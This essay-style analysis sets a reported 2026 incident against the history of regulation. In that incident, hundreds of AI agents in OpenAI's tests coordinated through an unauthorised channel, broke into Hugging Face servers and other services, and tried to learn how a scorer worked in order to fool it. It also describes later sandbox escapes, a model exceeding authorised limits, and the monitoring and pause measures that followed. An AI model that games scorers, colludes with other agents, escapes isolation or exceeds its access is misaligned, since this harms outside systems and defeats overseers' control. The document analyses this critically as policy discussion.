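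METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's research systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

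The agents had been trying to score well on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI identifies attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver of the attack, but METR concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

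Either account fits the 2016 warning, but METR's fits it more closely because the paper discussed tampering with the reward mechanism. Training may have made the problem worse, since OpenAI found that an earlier training run had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. The 2016 paper did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

The incident supports only limited conclusions. The agents were assigned to break into software, not to do ordinary office work. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls of its public product, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Some agents refused to take part. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their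 report, although METR wrote that any removal important to the conclusions was disclosed.

Still, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their models also hacked real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across the major developers. The damage so far has been modest, far short of the catastrophes that some researchers fear from the same tendency, so the 2016 warning has been only partly borne out.

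OpenAI also had a much more specific internal warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and let testing resume, but those in charge of the repair didn't know what the first team had seen. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first observation. It has since conceded that some of the early signals should have triggered a faster response.

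### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also began to monitor the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, one of the few published figures for the cost of a precaution in AI.

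Anthropic also paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new controls soon failed. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its systems, and they found several, which it then closed. In a separate review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times'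 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the clearest case of an AI developer dropping a product because of a warning, though nobody outside the company can tell how much harm it prevented. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before each stage of release. It acknowledges that this slows its releases.

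The pauses were short, and the companies decided when to start and end them. They were also too expensive to be merely symbolic. The second escape, in September, is a reason to doubt that the two-week pause in August was long enough, although that escape was far less serious than the first and OpenAI caught it quickly.

### Anthropic's pledge and the European delay

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, six months before the company paused some of its training. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

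Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. The argument is serious, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will stop. The events of August show that a company may pause without having promised to, but not that it would do so when a pause threatened its market position, which is when the old pledge would have mattered most.

The European Union also postponed legal duties. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to choose staff and banks use to assess borrowers. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law in force from 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU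 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Companies cannot easily comply with a rule before anyone has specified how, so some delay was reasonable, but it will harm people whom faulty systems wrongly reject for jobs or loans in the meantime. The delay made no difference to the Hugging Face incident, because the high-risk duties do not cover a developer's internal research tests.

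### The White House accord and what followed

The American government relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as hacking and biological weapons.
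2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
4. A committee of independent board members reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

These would address some of what went wrong at OpenAI, where monitoring did not cover the tests and one team's observations never reached another. But the accord is a single page with no means of enforcement, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's light approach with a June 2026 order in which the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models before release.

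On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It first met in mid-October. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said it had agreed on a way to ensure companies carry out the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

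The Federal Trade Commission has more power over the companies in the short term. It is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices and can compel executives to testify. By December 2026 the main federal response to the July incident was an investigation, a committee and a promise, because the Force's report is not due until early 2027.

### A table of AI warnings

The table classifies warnings as false or unresolved regardless of how people responded to them, and classifies the rest as "heeded" or "ignored" based on the response. These are prominent cases, so their proportions don't show how often warnings about AI are right.

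| Warning, date and source | Harm predicted | Action taken | Outcome by December 2026 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Systems pursue a score in unintended and harmful ways | Years of research and corrections, but no monitoring of the tests that went wrong | Agents broke into Hugging Face; damage limited | Ignored in part |
| GPT-2, February 2019, OpenAI | Mass-produced fake news, spam and impersonation | OpenAI held back the full model for nine months | No strong evidence of misuse when the full model came out | False, though heeded |
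| Biological weapons, July 2023, Amodei | Many more people able to carry out a large-scale attack | Stricter safeguards from 2025; new DNA rules in 2026 | No publicly reported attack; trial of 2025 models inconclusive | Unresolved |
| Elections, January 2024, World Economic Forum | False AI-generated content disrupts elections | Company agreement; American ruling on automated calls | Studies found no effect on results | False for 2024 |
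| Agents escaping isolation, May and June 2026, OpenAI staff and monitoring | Unauthorised access beyond the test | Testing continued, then resumed after partial repairs | The Hugging Face break-in | Ignored |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests | A model exceeds its authorised limits | OpenAI cancelled the October release | Harm avoided, if any, unknown | Heeded |

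## Arguments from the historical record to AI regulation

People who want AI regulated soon cite tobacco and fossil fuels, while people who want regulators to hold back cite encryption and electricity. Both groups chose cases whose outcomes they already knew, so neither set shows how often warnings about a new technology prove right. A case can still show why governments delayed or overreacted, but it is a guide to AI only if AI shares the features that led to the delay or overreaction.

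### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the case for acting early

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. He wrote that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

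1. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.
2. The available evidence understates the dangers of AI, because developers control much of it and some harms are hard to measure or have no precedent.
3. Some rules produce evidence and cost little even if the danger turns out to be small.
4. Governments should therefore adopt those rules now, without waiting for proof of harm.

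The tobacco history is accurate, but it supports a narrower lesson. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, an American Cancer Society study had found by 1954 that smokers had a 52 per cent higher death rate. The tobacco companies' research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", although Congress already had such evidence. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. In David Gee's terms this was late prevention. It shows the harm done by hiding or ignoring strong evidence, but little about acting before such evidence exists.

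Fossil fuels are a closer match to AI, because the early warnings were predictions. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that independent assessment of the companies' research could have led to better policy. This is doubtful, because they also report that academics were making similar projections. Disclosure would have weakened the industry's campaign, but governments already had the main finding and did little about it.

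Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations, which come from the 1965 tobacco hearing, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but people ask for evidence in much the same words whether or not the hazard is real. For example, a doctor who rightly opposed withdrawing the MMR vaccine in 1998 could have used any of the three.

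The second premise is stronger. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, but nine successes are compatible with a risk of more than one in four per flight. Casper and colleagues also point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not listed their ties to companies. Those five should have disclosed them, although a conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

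### Rules that produce evidence

The third premise depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

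They list 15 regulatory goals. Governments would set up AI research institutes, protect whistleblowers and require labels on AI-generated content. Developers would register their leading systems, report serious incidents, assess risks themselves and submit to independent assessment. They would also have to document their security, computing resources and procedures for shutting down a system. By the researchers' count in February 2025, the European Union had enacted nine of the 15 goals in full. Britain and the United States had each enacted one, by setting up a government institute.

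Past disclosure rules have often failed to prompt action. DuPont kept its findings on PFAS to itself even though American law required chemical companies to report substantial risks, and the eventual settlement cost the company little. No one followed up on Lucy Deane's official report on asbestos. A reporting rule therefore needs serious penalties and an official who has to respond to the reports. One of the 15 goals would help with the penalties by letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors'. None of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison had adopted it.

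The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, was also a lead writer of the California report. The article recommended a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. The California report recommends publishing safety practices, protecting outside researchers and collecting reports of harm, all of which are process rules. It also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

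Bommasani and colleagues use pesticides, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that left an industry able to thrive. They acknowledge that seat belt regulation moved far too slowly to be a model for AI, since the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt. They also warn that governments can enforce a building code within their borders much more easily than a rule on software, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. They do not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies.

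*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. The dilemma is serious for a ban but much milder for a reporting rule, which imposes little burden and helps supply the missing data. Still, Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence that current methods of managing AI risks work in practice, so supporters of process rules are also partly guessing.

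### Encryption, electricity and the case for restraint

In a 2019 paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that governments should replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle", which presumes that most new technologies do much more good than harm. That presumption is probably correct for technologies as a whole, but regulators mostly have to decide about the few that have prompted a warning. In Allan Mazur's sample of well-publicised warnings, more than half proved true.

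Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also studied AI in elections, rely on more specific history. They set out their general view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and applied it to misuse in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Together the essays make this argument:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy, which gave people time to adapt.
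2. Restricting a technology for fear of misuse can forfeit large benefits, as with encryption, whereas better defences dealt with computer worms at a lower cost.
3. Restrictions can keep powerful AI from attackers for only a few months, because the methods are well known and building a model takes no scarce material like enriched uranium.
4. Governments should therefore invest mainly in resilience, and restrict what companies may release only with an unusually strong justification.

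The first premise rests largely on the example of electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. This is good evidence about jobs and productivity but much weaker evidence about safety, as Kapoor and Narayanan recognise when they note that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. In 2025 they wrote that the risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the Hugging Face break-in is a counterexample, since it came from a developer's internal tests. Slow adoption also does not always protect people, since asbestos and leaded petrol spread gradually and still caused harm.

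Restrictions on encryption, for example, would have sacrificed too many benefits. The American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed a compulsory "back door" for officials and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The government was right to fear that criminals would use encryption, but it undervalued what everyone else would gain.

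Both sides of the debate over AI regulation cite the history of computer security. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 per cent of machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the internet's designers should have built in more security before the flaws became permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that software updates and rewards for reporting flaws brought such attacks under control without restricting access to computers. The two conclusions are compatible. Early security standards would probably have been worthwhile, but limits on who could use the internet would not. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think government action to improve security could plausibly have reduced the damage.

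Better defences are less reliable against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a software company can repair a flaw in days, while a health service has no equally fast way to treat an infected population. For this danger, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures are sensible, but they are also precautionary restrictions, imposed on the suppliers and users of biological materials instead of on AI companies.

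The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the later essay replies, thinks AI is different because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably object that he doesn't say where the government's powers would end. They also claim that restrictions delay access by only months, which is a good argument against relying on restrictions permanently but a poor one against a short delay that gives hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems.

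### How AI differs from earlier hazards

A measure is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real exceeds the action threshold, which is roughly the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if the danger is real. Some differences between AI and earlier hazards change the threshold, and others change the probability.

AI develops much faster than past regulators have acted. Regulators took a median of 12 years to act on the five warnings since 1956 in the European case histories. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, 24 generations would appear in that time. This lowers the threshold for measures that take years to set up, such as a reporting system, because a government that starts after the harm is clear will have the system too late. It raises the threshold for detailed technical limits, which soon go out of date. For example, some laws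 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Some AI harms also appear quickly. Mesothelioma took about 40 years to develop, whereas OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack within days. Waiting for evidence does less harm when the evidence arrives that soon, which is a reason for a higher threshold.

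Regulators could limit benzene to one part per million and leave most of its uses alone, but general-purpose AI has no comparable dose to limit. The same model may help one person design a vaccine and another plan an attack, so a limit strict enough to prevent the attack may also hinder work on the vaccine. Restricting a model's general abilities therefore requires a stronger case, which is a reason to restrict particular uses instead. Tests of a model are also weaker evidence of safety than measurements of workplace air. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test that finds no problem should therefore reduce the estimated probability of harm only a little.

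Monsanto and DuPont denied that their products were dangerous, but several AI developers have published warnings about theirs. These warnings affect the estimated probability of harm but not the threshold for acting on it. A company's warning about its own product is usually better evidence than its reassurance, because a warning may drive away customers. AI companies may also gain from a warning, however, if it makes their models seem powerful or leads to rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Developers who warn about general dangers can also still withhold the details. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on society. The case for compulsory disclosure therefore still holds, even though AI developers have been more willing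 than tobacco companies were to warn about their products.

The benefits forgone raise the threshold, most of all for broad or long restrictions. Patients lost nothing by giving up DES in pregnancy, but giving up a general-purpose technology could delay new medicines and other advances. The loss depends on how long the restriction lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the economic benefits take decades to arrive, delaying one new model by a few months would forfeit few of them, which weakens the case against short delays.

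The threshold for regulation is lower when the harm would be irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so an openly published model resembles PCBs in this respect. The most extreme fear is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas. Regulation can also be hard to reverse, as the saccharin label showed, and governments seldom give up emergency powers quickly. Irreversibility is therefore also a reason for caution about permanent controls.

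According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor have written elsewhere that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to check the estimate against. They are right to distrust precise figures, but a government still has to decide whether to restrict the technology, and leaving it unrestricted makes sense only if the probability is below the threshold.

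### Measures in order of what they cost if the fear is wrong

The table starts with the cheapest measures. The last two columns give a judgement of what the historical record supports when serious harm is unlikely and when it is likely.

| Measure | Loss if the fear is wrong | Harm unlikely | Harm likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Staff time | Supported | Supported, but insufficient alone |
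| Registration and published risk assessments | Paperwork and some trade secrets | Supported | Supported, but insufficient alone |
| Better general defences, such as DNA screening and software repairs | Public money, though the defences also stop attacks without AI | Supported | Supported |
| Independent testing before release | Fees and some delay | Supported for the most capable models | Supported |
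| Compulsory safeguards and monitoring | Higher computing costs and some blocked legitimate requests | Supported if the harm would be very large | Supported |
| A government licence for each release | Delay to every product and an advantage for large firms | Not supported | Supported for the most dangerous abilities |
| A ban on publishing model weights | Less research, and less access for people with few resources | Not supported | Supported for the most dangerous models |
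| A general halt in training | Delayed benefits in every field | Not supported | Supported only if narrower measures would fail |

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose the feared harm would cost society 1,000 units. A reporting system costs 1 unit and prevents 5 per cent of the harm, safeguards cost 20 and prevent 30 per cent, and a halt costs 200 and prevents 50 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, reporting is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2 per cent, safeguards above about 7 per cent and a halt above 40 per cent. But a government that could require safeguards instead should choose the halt only if the probability is above 90 per cent, because the halt costs 180 units more and prevents at most another 200 units of harm. If the harm were ten times larger, that threshold would fall to 9 per cent. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree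 about a halt if they expect harms of different sizes or have different confidence in the safeguards.

Past failures to look for harm support reporting on AI even when the probability of harm is low. For example, the Public Health Service never did the research on leaded petrol, which would have been worth its small cost even if the petrol had proved harmless. Reporting could also show which fears about AI are exaggerated, so people who favour restraint in regulation have reason to want it too.

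Licensing has a mixed record. The American drug approval system kept thalidomide off the market but also delayed beta blockers. Requiring a licence for every AI product would cause similar delays across the whole field. If tests showed that a model could give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, requiring a licence only for models with that ability would be much easier to justify. Governments took a similar approach to CFCs and PCBs, first restricting the uses that people could most easily give up.

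None of the historical cases involved halting the development of a general-purpose technology, so the evidence on halts is indirect. Japan's closure of its reactors and Europe's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine show that stopping something useful can kill people. Neither shows what a halt in AI training would do, since existing models would remain available and people would lose only future improvements. A halt would have to cover developers in several countries, or the most careful developers would stop while others continued.

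A pause on one model after a specific failure, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, is much less disruptive than a general halt and needs much less evidence to justify it. Governments can also prepare for a wider halt without ordering one. They could require developers to show they can stop a training run safely, and agree in advance with other countries on how to verify a halt. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have been a similar precaution.
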